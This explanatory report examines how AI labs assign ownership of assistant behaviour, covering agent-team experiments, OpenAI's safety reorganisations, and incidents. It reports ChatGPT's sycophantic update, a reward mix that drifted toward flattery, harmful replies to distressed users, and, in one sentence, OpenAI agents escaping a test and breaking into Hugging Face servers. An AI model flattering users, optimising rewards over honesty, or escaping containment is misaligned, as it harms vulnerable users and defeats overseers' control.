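For an assistant's behavior, the research on dangerous emergencies is more encouraging than the original experiment. If a model starts giving instructions for poisoning people, many employees will probably recognize the danger and someone will raise it. Slightly overconfident tax advice looks more like the mild situations in which the bystander effect is stronger. Employees also have assigned jobs, unlike strangers who witness a street fight. An employee may have good reason to think that bad tax advice is another team's responsibility,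 and may annoy that team by interfering.

### Teams of AI agents

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied teams of AI agents in which the agents had job descriptions. An agent here is a program, built on a language model, that can write files, run code and hand work to other agents. The researchers ran every test with five Claude models, using the same model for every agent in a team. Two of the four authors work for Anthropic.

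In the main task, agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a business goal of spending no more than $1,000 per patient on average. These goals were incompatible because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating 27 of them, the minimum for the safety goal, would bring the average to $1,445. The agents had to decide which goal to sacrifice, and by how much.

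Sometimes one agent did all the work. In the ordinary team, a manager divided the work among eight coding agents that could not message one another. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the ordinary team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about five with Opus 4.1 and one with Sonnet 4.6.

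The researchers then changed how the team worked. In one version, all the agents shared a group chat. In others, they reviewed each other's work, with or without instructions to look for safety problems. In another, the researchers told every coding agent that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system. They also tried a safety lead, a coding agent responsible for the finished system and allowed to change any file, and a safety document that the manager wrote before dividing the work.

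The second programming task was to recommend 50 news articles from a set in which the most popular were mostly misinformation. Its safety score was the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation. The table shows the gain in safety over the ordinary team, in percentage points, averaged across all five models.

| Arrangement | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |
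| Team with group chat | 12.5 (not statistically significant) | 4.3 |
| Team with safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 (not statistically significant) |
| Team with safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |

On the sepsis task, naming a lead closed the whole gap on average, although it worked unevenly with two of the models. Neither reviews nor telling every agent that it was responsible reliably closed the gap. On the news task, a lead alone made almost no difference. Only combining a lead with a document worked fairly consistently across both tasks.

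To find out why, the researchers had another model read the agents' transcripts and record whether any agent tested the complete program on real data, noticed the harm, and tried to fix it. Agents in ordinary teams did these things less often, and on the sepsis task the differences accounted for 84% of the gap between one agent and a team. This percentage is weaker evidence than the gains in the table, because the researchers assigned the team arrangements at random but only observed the testing and fixing. The safety document hardly changed how often agents tested or noticed harm. It seems to have made each agent more cautious in its own part of the work.

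The news task suggests that a lead can fail because responsibility for fixing a problem is of limited use to a team that doesn't recognize the problem, as GM's engineers also found. Agents in ordinary teams noticed harm in about 7% of runs on the news task, compared with 27% on the sepsis task, and the three recorded behaviors explained little of the gap.

In a third set of tests, teams of 11 or 12 agents wrote consulting proposals for ten imaginary clients. Some requests were harmless, such as managing a car plant's waste, while others involved predatory lending or evading sanctions. With Opus 4.1, teams wrote proposals that another Claude model scored as less ethical than a single agent's. Adding an ethics lead from outside the chain of command raised the teams' scores above the single agent's. Most other models had smaller gaps between teams and single agents.

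These results support giving a named member both responsibility for the whole and the means to change it. They don't show which of the two matters more, because the safety lead had both. One variant suggests that responsibility alone may not be enough. Coding agents had to report safety concerns to the manager, who was responsible for deciding what to do but had no tools for editing files, and this did not reliably help. A behavior team that can only ask researchers to alter a training run is in a similar position to that manager.

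The comparison with human teams has limits. As Srinivasan and colleagues point out, developers train agents to follow instructions closely, so an agent that ignores a fault outside its part may just be doing what it was told. Unlike an employee who wants to delay a colleague's launch, these agents had no budget to protect and no boss who might resent interference. The experiment also counted a shift toward safety as an improvement even though it cost money. A real company would have to decide how much cost the lead could impose on the other functions, which would want a say in that decision.

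### Who gets the blame

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four online experiments, with 1,801 participants, on how people assign responsibility when a shared task goes wrong. Participants imagined a two-member team that processed bank loans and read that an audit had found the team responsible for an error. In most versions the error was serious, such as discriminatory lending. Half of the participants read that a person worked with an AI system, and half that the person worked with a colleague. They then used a slider from 0 to 100 to divide responsibility between the two team members.

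Participants gave the person between 7 and 14 points more responsibility when the teammate was an AI, whether they imagined themselves or somebody else in the job. In the third experiment, for example, people assigned themselves an average of 58.9 points when paired with an AI and 48.5 when paired with a colleague. Nothing in the descriptions suggested that either teammate had caused the error.

The researchers attribute the shift to perceived autonomy. In the second experiment, participants thought the AI was less free than a human colleague to choose what to do, and this difference statistically explained a little under half of the effect. Their beliefs about how much of a mind the AI had did not explain the effect.

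The participants judged short descriptions of one industry and had no job or reputation at risk. A bank employee facing dismissal might be quicker to blame the software. In the first experiment, people paired with an AI still assigned it slightly more than half of the responsibility, giving themselves 47.8 points. The slider also didn't let them assign any responsibility to the manager who had paired them with the AI or the company that had built it. Investigators in a GM-style inquiry could have traced the error to either.

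Even so, the finding matters for deployers that pair an employee with an assistant and tell customers that a human checks its work. If the assistant gives a borrower bad advice, the employee may accept most of the blame, and everyone else may assign it to her. She probably can't retrain the model, and she may not be able to see the system prompt her company wrote.

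## How AI labs have assigned the work

The public knows more about how OpenAI divides responsibility for its assistant than about how any other lab does, because OpenAI publishes some of this information and its internal memos often reach reporters. Between December 2023 and July 2026, the company created, merged or closed behavior and safety teams at least six times, so any statement about who owns what there needs a date.

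### The people who shape ChatGPT's personality

In early 2025, a research group at OpenAI called the Model Behavior team came closest to owning ChatGPT's everyday manner. When OpenAI released a much longer version of its Model Spec that year, the team's founder, Joanne Jang, and another member, Laurentia Romaniuk, presented it to the press. In an interview published by the news site techyes, Romaniuk said they wanted "to bring these internal discussions to the public".

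In August 2025, four months after the update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, chief research officer Mark Chen told staff that the team's roughly 14 researchers would join the larger Post Training team and report to its lead, Max Schwarzer. TechCrunch's *OpenAI reorganizes research team behind ChatGPT's personality* (2025) reported the memo, and OpenAI confirmed the change. Jang left the team to start OAI Labs, which TechCrunch described as a group inventing new interfaces for working with AI.

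The move brought the researchers closer to the reward signals and training data used to change the models' behavior. It also gave them a manager who was responsible for improving the models in every respect and would have to weigh a fault in tone against a gain in coding. No public information shows whether the researchers gained or lost influence over launches.

OpenAI's job postings suggest that several teams now do this work. *Research Engineer/Research Scientist- Personal AGI, Model Experience* describes a team that shapes "the default character and behavior of ChatGPT". *Research Engineer / Research Scientist* describes a Personality & Model Behavior team, which studies emotional intelligence and wants to build models that feel tailored to each user. Both teams belong to a larger one called Personal AGI. The agent personality team mentioned earlier is instead in the part of the company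 that trains agents. The postings are undated, so two of them may describe the same team under an old and a new name.

If these teams are separate, a single fault could involve all of them. Suppose the woman who wanted to stop her antidepressant had asked ChatGPT about it. The Model Experience team would be responsible for the default answer. If ChatGPT had learned that she likes encouragement and congratulated her for that reason, the fault might lie with the Personality & Model Behavior team. If an agent had then canceled her repeat prescription, the agent team would be involved too.

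OpenAI pays well for this work, offering $295,000 to $555,000 a year plus equity in the two Personal AGI postings and up to $445,000 in the agent posting. In all three, it is looking mainly for people with strong technical skills. It doesn't ask for a doctor, a teacher or a tax adviser in any of them, although the agent team works with outside experts. That team also studies which behaviors lead to trust, satisfaction, "continued use, and successful outcomes". Flattery could improve the first three while making the outcome worse, and OpenAI doesn't specify in the posting which should count for more.

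### Users in crisis and the ethics lead

OpenAI gave some sensitive subjects to other people. Its model policy team worked out how ChatGPT should respond to users in a mental health crisis. Andrea Vallone, who led this research, left in late 2025, and OpenAI said her team would temporarily report to Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems. Heidecke left in July 2026. It is unclear from public reports who runs the work now.

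The boundary between this team and the personality researchers is hard to draw. A user who writes that everyone would be better off without her is plainly in crisis. A user who has slept badly for a month and wants ChatGPT to agree that her friends are against her may or may not be in crisis, but an overly agreeable reply could harm her either way.

OpenAI also had an ethics lead, Chloé Bakalar, from August 2025 to July 2026. The Financial Times article *OpenAI's head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining* cited a person familiar with her role as saying that she was the company's only dedicated ethicist and that it had not replaced her. She had worked mainly on ethical approaches to developing models, on how people interact with AI, and on machine consciousness. An OpenAI spokesperson responded that "AI ethics doesn't live with one owner or team at OpenAI" and that several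 research teams build it into the models.

Bakalar had argued much the same, telling a conference that ethics was everyone's responsibility and that no single person should be the moral center of an AI developer. Somebody still has to notice when every team has missed something, even though it is sensible for everyone to think about ethics and one ethicist could not have reviewed everything ChatGPT does. Srinivasan and colleagues found that making every AI agent in a team responsible for safety did not reliably help. Nothing public indicates that Bakalar could change a model or stop a launch, so she may have had only what Abbott called advisory control.

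### OpenAI's safety teams since 2023

Dave Willner led trust and safety at OpenAI until July 2023. Techyes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023), citing The Information, reports that the company gave up looking for his successor and replaced the division with three teams. Safety Systems would work on deploying advanced models safely, Superalignment would look for ways to align AI that is more intelligent than people, and Preparedness would assess the risks of new models. Safety Systems was the only team whose task came close to covering the everyday advice an assistant gives.

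| Date | Change at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| December 2023 | Three teams replace the trust and safety division |
| May 2024 | Superalignment closes after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, leave |
| 2024 | Aleksander Mądry, the founding head of Preparedness, moves to another research role |
| October 2024 | The AGI Readiness team closes after its leader, Miles Brundage, resigns |
| August 2025 | The Model Behavior team joins Post Training |
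| February 2026 | The Mission Alignment team closes |
| July 2026 | The safety teams move under a vice president of research and safety |
| End of July 2026 | Senior staff in other teams take over parts of Preparedness's work; OpenAI denies closing the team |

Teams often closed when their leaders left. OpenAI started Superalignment with a promise of 20% of its computing power, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, and closed it within a year. When Leike left, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI also reassigned Mądry about a year after he set up Preparedness, Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*, but that team continued.

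A team's name can reveal little about its work, as coverage of the end of OpenAI's Mission Alignment team shows. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the team had existed to promote the company's mission and that its seven employees had been moved to other teams. Ftrain quotes a TechCrunch article that similarly described the team as communicating the mission to the public and staff. But TechCrunch's *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* also called it OpenAI's internal unit for alignment, the effort to make AI act in line with human interests. The Next Web considered it the successor to Superalignment.

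If Platformer is right, closing the team had little direct effect on how ChatGPT behaves. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and announced in July that he was leaving. OpenAI did not stop all alignment work in February, because it still had a head of alignment, Mia Glaese, in July.

The largest change came that same month. Maxwell Zeff reported in Wired that Heidecke was leaving after a reorganization meant to integrate safety with research. Chen told staff that the safety teams would report to Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams at the company, became interim head of safety systems under Glaese. Chen said OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, which created "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before".

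### Whether the Preparedness team still exists

In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, and that senior people in existing teams had taken over subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. Weeks before the change, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

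OpenAI disputed this. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed the newspaper's account and a day later added a spokesperson's reply: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improving AI all reported to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. Constantin acknowledged she should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing.

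In both accounts, the work continues and different people lead different subjects. The accounts differ on whether those people still form a team. Ownership depends more on whether someone looks at all the results together and can act on them. A model might look acceptable to both the biology lead and the cybersecurity lead, yet be dangerous in a way that only someone comparing their findings would see. OpenAI says Jain is that person. But according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, OpenAI also had a head of Preparedness in July, whom it had hired earlier in the year. The spokesperson's published reply did not mention that post.

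A separate body, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews severe risks. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on such risks, the group advises the company's leadership, which makes the decision. In April 2025 an OpenAI spokesperson told the publication Obsolete that Sandhini Agarwal had been leading the group for two months and was making "all of the evaluation calls" about which safeguards were necessary, which suggests that leadership usually followed her advice. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported that Agarwal left in July 2026. Public accounts of that summer's changes do not name her successor.

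So many safety leaders have left OpenAI that Gizmodo compared the job to playing drums in Spinal Tap, the fictional band that keeps losing its drummers. The departures are weak evidence of OpenAI's priorities. Heidecke's predecessor, Lilian Weng, left to help found another company, and in the summer of 2026 OpenAI also lost its chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer. Gizmodo found no direct evidence that OpenAI was cutting safety procedures to release products faster. But whatever the reason for the turnover, a new head of safety may not know which earlier faults staff fixed without recording them, or which promises the company made to outsiders.

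### Who maintains the Model Spec

Any OpenAI employee can comment on the Model Spec or propose a change. In its March 2026 account of the process, OpenAI reported that dozens of people had written parts of the text and that "a broad set of cross-functional stakeholders" approves final updates. It did not name a person or team as the document's owner, or explain who counts as a stakeholder, what happens when stakeholders disagree, or whether an executive can overrule them. It did say that people often reach real consensus once they write down the trade-offs precisely.

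This process lets many functions help set the intended behavior, but writing a rule does not change the model. In the Model Spec, OpenAI usually tries to describe behavior that it expects to achieve within about three months. It has also published tests that compare its models with the document. When training produces behavior that contradicts the document, OpenAI treats this as a serious bug and changes either the behavior or the document.

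Whoever chooses between changing the model and changing the rule has a good deal of power. Suppose the Model Spec requires ChatGPT to express doubt, but a new model sounds certain when answering tax questions. Researchers could retrain the model, which might take weeks, or the stakeholders could decide that firm answers serve users better and revise the rule. Revising it can be justified, since a rule may turn out to be wrong. But if nobody has to justify the change, the people who failed to meet the standard can ask to have it lowered.

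OpenAI revised the Model Spec again on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models taking more consequential actions need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. OpenAI organized the revised Spec around five values and added a section on how a model should use context, such as earlier conversations, to understand what people want. It also removed much of the detailed style guidance, as Newsroom America reported.

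In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts and judged them similar overall, but objected to some of the cuts. OpenAI had removed whole sections that told the model to love humanity and to be curious. It described this as removing style guidance, and Mowshowitz answered that loving humanity is not a style. As with GM's "customer convenience" label, the category affects who takes an interest, since a safety team is unlikely to object to cuts in style guidance.

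Mowshowitz also noticed that OpenAI had moved the rule about controlling and disclosing the side effects of a model's actions from the highest level of authority to one that users can override. He disliked the change, though he reported an AI model's opinion that it would make little practical difference, given what users could already do. OpenAI listed the change in its public changelog, so outsiders can see and debate it, but they can't see who proposed it, who objected or who made the decision.

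### Anthropic's named authors

Anthropic published its constitution for Claude in January 2026 with a list of authors. Amanda Askell, who leads the company's work on Claude's character, was the main author. Joe Carlsmith wrote large parts of it. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer, helped set its direction and worked on how Claude would learn to follow it. Earlier Claude models commented on drafts.

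At Anthropic, the person who did the most to write down the model's intended character also leads the team that trains it. Unlike the policy group in the tax example, she doesn't have to persuade a separate research group that a passage matters before anyone tries to teach it to the model. If training shows that a passage is too vague to follow, she will probably find out quickly and can rewrite it. The document also has a named author, so colleagues know whom to ask about a difficult sentence.

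People who both write the standard and train the model may judge the results generously or miss what the standard leaves out. A team devoted to character may also see bad tax advice as another team's responsibility. Under OpenAI's process, a lawyer or product manager who sees the problem differently has a clear invitation to propose a change.

Anthropic's constitution is meant to have final authority over the company's other guidelines and training targets when they conflict with it, which on paper gives the people who write it a strong position. But the document doesn't explain who must approve an amendment or who decides whether a training target conflicts with it. It asks Claude to defer to Anthropic's official decision-making processes and mentions internal safeguards against misuse of those processes, without naming the people involved.

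Anthropic assigns responsibility for severe risks more clearly. Under the 2024 and 2025 versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether safeguards are sufficient for a release. Kaplan, who also helped set Claude's intended behavior, became that officer in October 2024 and so shared the power to stop a release over catastrophic risk. The policy does not cover ordinary bad advice, and the Safeguards team's work starts from misuse.

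| Part of ownership | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the intended behavior | Staff from many functions approve the Model Spec | Named authors, led by the head of character work, wrote the constitution |
| Changing it | Post-training and agent teams | The character team and other training staff |
| Blocking a release over severe risks | Leadership decides on the Safety Advisory Group's advice | The chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide |
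| Blocking a release over everyday advice | No named person | No named person |
| Answering for failures inside the company | No named person | No named person |

The last two rows reflect what the companies have published. Either may have an internal list that assigns these duties.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Other large developers have partly disclosed their arrangements. In October 2024 Google moved the team behind its Gemini app into Google DeepMind, its AI lab. Chief executive Sundar Pichai said the move would improve feedback between the groups and make post-training more efficient. It put product staff and the researchers who train the model under the same boss, who could decide what to do when the results of a user trial conflicted with an expert tester's judgment. Google DeepMind also has a Responsibility and Safety Council, which reviews models before release.

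In August 2025, Reuters reported on a leaked internal Meta document on what the company's chatbots could say. Legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it. The leak is rare evidence of which departments signed off on an assistant's intended behavior, but it doesn't show who could have overruled them.

Microsoft builds models and deploys those of other labs. Its Office of Responsible AI writes company-wide rules and advises on sensitive uses, while product teams build and test their own assistants. In Abbott's terms, the office has intellectual control and leaves much of the practice to the product teams. xAI began publishing the system prompts of its assistant, Grok, in May 2025. Readers can follow changes to the prompts, but the text doesn't identify which employee had the authority to make them.

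This is not enough information to compare the companies fairly. A company may have a very clear owner for its assistant's behavior but disclose little about it, while OpenAI gives critics more to find fault with because it publishes a great deal.

### The dispute over placing safety inside research

Zeff reported that Chen wanted the July 2026 reorganization to make safety work part of developing the most advanced models, so that it could influence decisions about models, products and launches sooner and more directly. A safety team that first sees a model shortly before launch can ask for a filter or a delay, while a team involved months earlier might change the training data so that a fault never appears. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a similar argument for the later changes to Preparedness. Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* reports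 that he said they would integrate research, safety, security and model development more deeply.

Some evidence from outside the AI labs supports Chen. The health physicists Huising studied kept their authority through regular work in the laboratories, and the safety lead in the experiments with AI agents could edit any file.

The critics are more worried about what happens when safety staff and researchers disagree. As The Next Web summarized their argument, a safety team that reports to research has less independence and less leverage to delay or block a product. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, a newsletter article, pointed out that the safety teams report to Glaese, who reports to Chen, the chief research officer. If a safety researcher wants to delay a model and Glaese refuses, the next person to ask is Chen, who is in charge of producing models.

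The case of GM's ignition switch supports this side. Its engineer approved a substandard part on his own. If someone outside his line of work had been required to check the part against the specification, they might have caught the fault before any customer bought a car.

Chen and the critics are partly discussing different powers, since Chen's argument is about changing a model's behavior and theirs is about blocking a release. Moving safety staff into research could make it easier for them to change behavior but harder to block a release. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the problem. Early influence is probably worth more for flattery or overconfidence, which come largely from training. A veto matters most when a late test finds something serious in a nearly finished model and a competitor is about to release its own.

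A safety committee of OpenAI's board provides a possible check from outside the research organization. In September 2024 it gained the power to delay a release over safety concerns. But a board committee meets occasionally, relies on others to report problems, and is unlikely to take up a complaint about tax advice.

Little evidence exists about how the July arrangement has worked. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI would slow the development of its next model, Astra, to strengthen its internal security controls. The company was therefore willing to accept some delay under the new structure, but the decision followed a very public incident, and the newspaper did not say who had asked for the delay. Successful early influence is also difficult to see from outside, because there is no blocked launch to count whether a safety researcher persuades a colleague to remove bad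 training data or is ignored.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

A dispute in October 2026 concerned what OpenAI's safety researchers were allowed to do on their own judgment. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported on October 2 that the company had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni after an internal investigation, and that some of the information allegedly shared may have gone to an outside AI safety organization.

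They responded with a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. On October 9 OpenAI said publicly that it had fired the three for a breach of trust and that they had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that the dismissals were "about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not describe the violation further, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

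Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak said talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni, who worked with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believed the company had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. They also feared that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

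The public facts don't establish which account is right. A lab has good reason to control what employees share outside the company, since a careless message could expose a security weakness or a customer's data. But an outside evaluator is of little use if employees are afraid to answer its questions. Both concerns could apply to the same message, and deciding between them requires knowing what the message contained and what the policy said.

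An organization chart would not have helped the three judge how far they could go. It shows formal authority, such as who reports to whom and who can approve a document, but not whether a researcher can safely give an evaluator an unwelcome answer. It also leaves out the favors, habits and trust that made Huising's two groups so different despite their equal formal powers. Even insiders can find the formal arrangements hard to follow. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete in 2025 that information about safety procedures was closely compartmentalized, adding, "I could never really tell what we had promised".

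## Incidents in which a behavior fell between functions

The best-documented failure of an assistant's behavior followed an update that OpenAI made in April 2025 to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI published a long explanation a week after the release. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. The two accounts agree on most of the events, but neither is neutral, because OpenAI was explaining its own mistake and the Times interviewed at least one member of the team whose advice OpenAI had rejected.

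### How the update reached users

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update. He had worked on consumer products at Dropbox and Instacart, and in early 2023 he had OpenAI start tracking how often people used ChatGPT. Some colleagues objected because, until then, they had judged their work by how impressive its demonstrations were. By April 2025, the share of users who came back each day or week had become an important measure.

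Engineers made many versions of the new model, each with slightly different training. They put the few that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety into A/B tests with users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the answers from one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

An update to ChatGPT combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under its answers. A thumbs-down is useful because it usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI concluded that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

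As a hypothetical example, suppose the main signal scores a candid answer two points above a flattering one, while user ratings put the flattering answer three points ahead. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the candid answer wins by one point (0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 3). If the two signals have equal weight, the flattering answer wins by half a point (0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2), and training makes flattery more likely even though nobody decided that the model should flatter people.

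The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault. It measured ratings, preferences and usage, which overlapped heavily with what the new training signal rewarded, so a model that had learned to please users was likely to do well. OpenAI's automated tests of behavior also looked good.

The Model Behavior team, which OpenAI later merged into its Post Training team, then tried HH in what the company calls a vibe check. A team member told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that HH felt off, was too eager to prolong the conversation, and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI went with the numbers over this judgment.

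- **Thursday, April 24:** OpenAI began releasing the update.
- **Friday, April 25:** The release was complete. Chief executive Sam Altman announced that it had "improved both intelligence and personality".
- **Saturday and Sunday:** Staff watched early usage while users complained of absurd flattery. One had mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage.
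- **Monday, April 28:** The teams that worked on ChatGPT met in an improvised war room in San Francisco. OpenAI began restoring the previous version, from late March.
- **Friday, May 2:** OpenAI published its longer explanation and called the decision to launch "the wrong call".

### A missing test and an overruled warning

OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, but none of the tests required before a model's launch measured it. Researchers at the company were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on ChatGPT, but their work had not become part of the launch process. Other staff had started on sycophancy tests but had not finished them. Anthropic had built such a test in 2022, so it was known how to make one. Nobody had taken on the task of making sure that a sycophancy test existed and ran before each launch. The researchers were close to being ajurisdictional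 in Lybeck's sense, meaning that they knew about the problem but had no duty to act on it.

The failure involving the Model Behavior team's warning was different because nobody had dropped the task. The team regarded ChatGPT's tone as its job, noticed the fault and reported it before the launch, but the decision-makers considered the report and overruled it.

The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. According to three employees, the team set up a channel on Slack, a workplace chat service, to discuss HH's sycophancy. OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, though some testers were more worried about tone and style and others felt the model was "slightly" off. On OpenAI's account, the decision-makers were weighing a vague unease against good data. But if the employees are right and the decision-makers were told about sycophancy by name, then the decision-makers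 launched a model with a specific fault that the company's own specification warned against. Both accounts could be true if the team was more precise in its own channel than in its report. A complaint about tone, like General Motors' "customer convenience" label, sounds less urgent than a complaint about safety.

A company needs different remedies for these two failures. It can assign an unclaimed task to somebody, such as a researcher who must have a sycophancy test ready before the next launch. A team whose objection managers have already heard and rejected needs the power to stop the release, or a rule that makes overruling it harder. In April the lack of a test probably made managers more likely to overrule the team, because it had only its taste to set against an A/B result.

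The missing part of ownership was the power to block a release. The Model Spec had set the intended behavior, and OpenAI's staff changed the model's behavior within days once the company decided to act. But unlike a failed safety test, an objection about flattery could not stop a launch by itself.

OpenAI promised to correct this. It said it would block launches over problems with personality, reliability, invented facts or deception, even when the evidence was a tester's judgment and the A/B results looked good. It also said it would explicitly approve the model's behavior before each launch, add tests for sycophancy, and sometimes let volunteers try a version early. It did not say which person or team would give the approval. A formal right to block launches could change little if the same executives still weigh testers' objections against user numbers, although they would at least have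 to record that they had considered the objections.

### Distress that investigators did not look for

In March 2025, a month before HH, Altman and other leaders received many strange emails. The senders described conversations in which ChatGPT had understood them as no person ever had. Altman forwarded the emails to a few senior colleagues and asked them to look into it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this "got it on our radar".

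OpenAI's investigations team searched for three kinds of misuse of ChatGPT: fraud, foreign influence operations and, as the law required, child exploitation material. It did not yet search conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, so the company could not see how common disturbing conversations were. A system built to catch users who do something wrong would miss someone who becomes convinced that he is living in a computer simulation, because he has broken no rule.

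Employees had worried about such users for years. In 2020 Replika ran its chatbot companions on OpenAI's technology, and some of its customers said they needed them to manage depression or suicidal feelings. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested the underlying model with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and found some of its answers disturbing. Her colleagues argued over whether OpenAI should allow this use. Replika and OpenAI eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content. Krueger told the reporters that some of the later harm was "not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

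In the fall of 2024, safety researchers at OpenAI and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied emotional attachment to ChatGPT. They analyzed surveys of more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't prove that heavy use harmed them, because unhappy people may turn to a chatbot more often, but it was a reason to look at real conversations. The researchers knew that some users might be at risk, and the investigators could search for them, but nobody was responsible for connecting the two teams' work.

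The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to the hospital and three died. Adam Raine, a California teenager, began talking with ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and died in April. ChatGPT had sometimes suggested a crisis line but had also discouraged him from telling his family. His parents sued OpenAI in August, and the company acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations.

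The HH update explains few of these cases, because it was available for less than a week. The longer-lasting failure was that OpenAI had no regular way of learning about such conversations, so nobody there could properly answer for this kind of harm. OpenAI might have had a good reason to hesitate, because searching private conversations for signs of mental illness is intrusive. But it was already searching them for fraud, and it could have studied an anonymous sample before deciding whether to do more.

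### What OpenAI changed and measured

Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave an internal talk in June 2025 about protecting vulnerable users. Colleagues afterwards told him stories about their friends and relatives, and some offered to help. In August OpenAI released GPT-5, which was less flattering and pushed back against delusions, and an October update was meant to recognize distress better. OpenAI also began searching for discussions of suicide and self-harm, prompting people to take breaks, and alerting parents whose children described plans to hurt themselves.

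OpenAI then published figures on how many users were affected. According to Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, in a given week 0.07% of users showed signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% showed signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.15% expressed suicidal intent. ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly users, so these shares come to about 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the other two.

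These numbers show how many troubled people use ChatGPT, but not how many it has harmed. Mental illness is common, so any product with 800 million users would have many mentally ill users. OpenAI also had no comparable figures from before April, because it had not been looking for such users. So nobody can tell from these numbers whether the flattering versions made more people unwell.

OpenAI reported that ChatGPT answers falling short of its intended behavior in these situations had dropped by 65% to 80% since August. It also had 170 physicians and psychologists review more than 1,800 answers, and they judged that the new model gave 39% to 52% fewer bad answers than GPT-4o. The reviewers disagreed up to 29% of the time about whether an answer was desirable, so it was uncertain what the model should have been aiming for.

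Common Sense Media, a group that rates media for families, worked with psychiatrists at Stanford to compare GPT-5 with GPT-4o. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab involved, said GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave more specific advice. It still missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations, where OpenAI had admitted its safeguards were weak.

### Meta's chatbot standards

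Meta's rules for its chatbots had passed through several functions, unlike the search for distress at OpenAI. Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows* republishes an August 2025 Reuters article about the leaked rules, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The document was more than 200 pages long and set out which chatbot answers staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's products. The company's chief ethicist was among the staff who approved it.

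These standards allowed a chatbot to hold romantic or sensual conversations with a child, and to write false statements about a real person's health if it added that they were untrue. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. The company removed the passages about children after Reuters asked about them, and its spokesman Andy Stone called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies".

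If Stone was right, every function that approved the document had missed or accepted a passage that contradicted company policy. Global News does not report who read which pages. Lawyers may have checked for legal liability while engineers checked whether contractors could apply the rules. Each group may have assumed that someone else had considered what was good for a child, just as two clinicians who receive the same alert can each assume that the other will respond.

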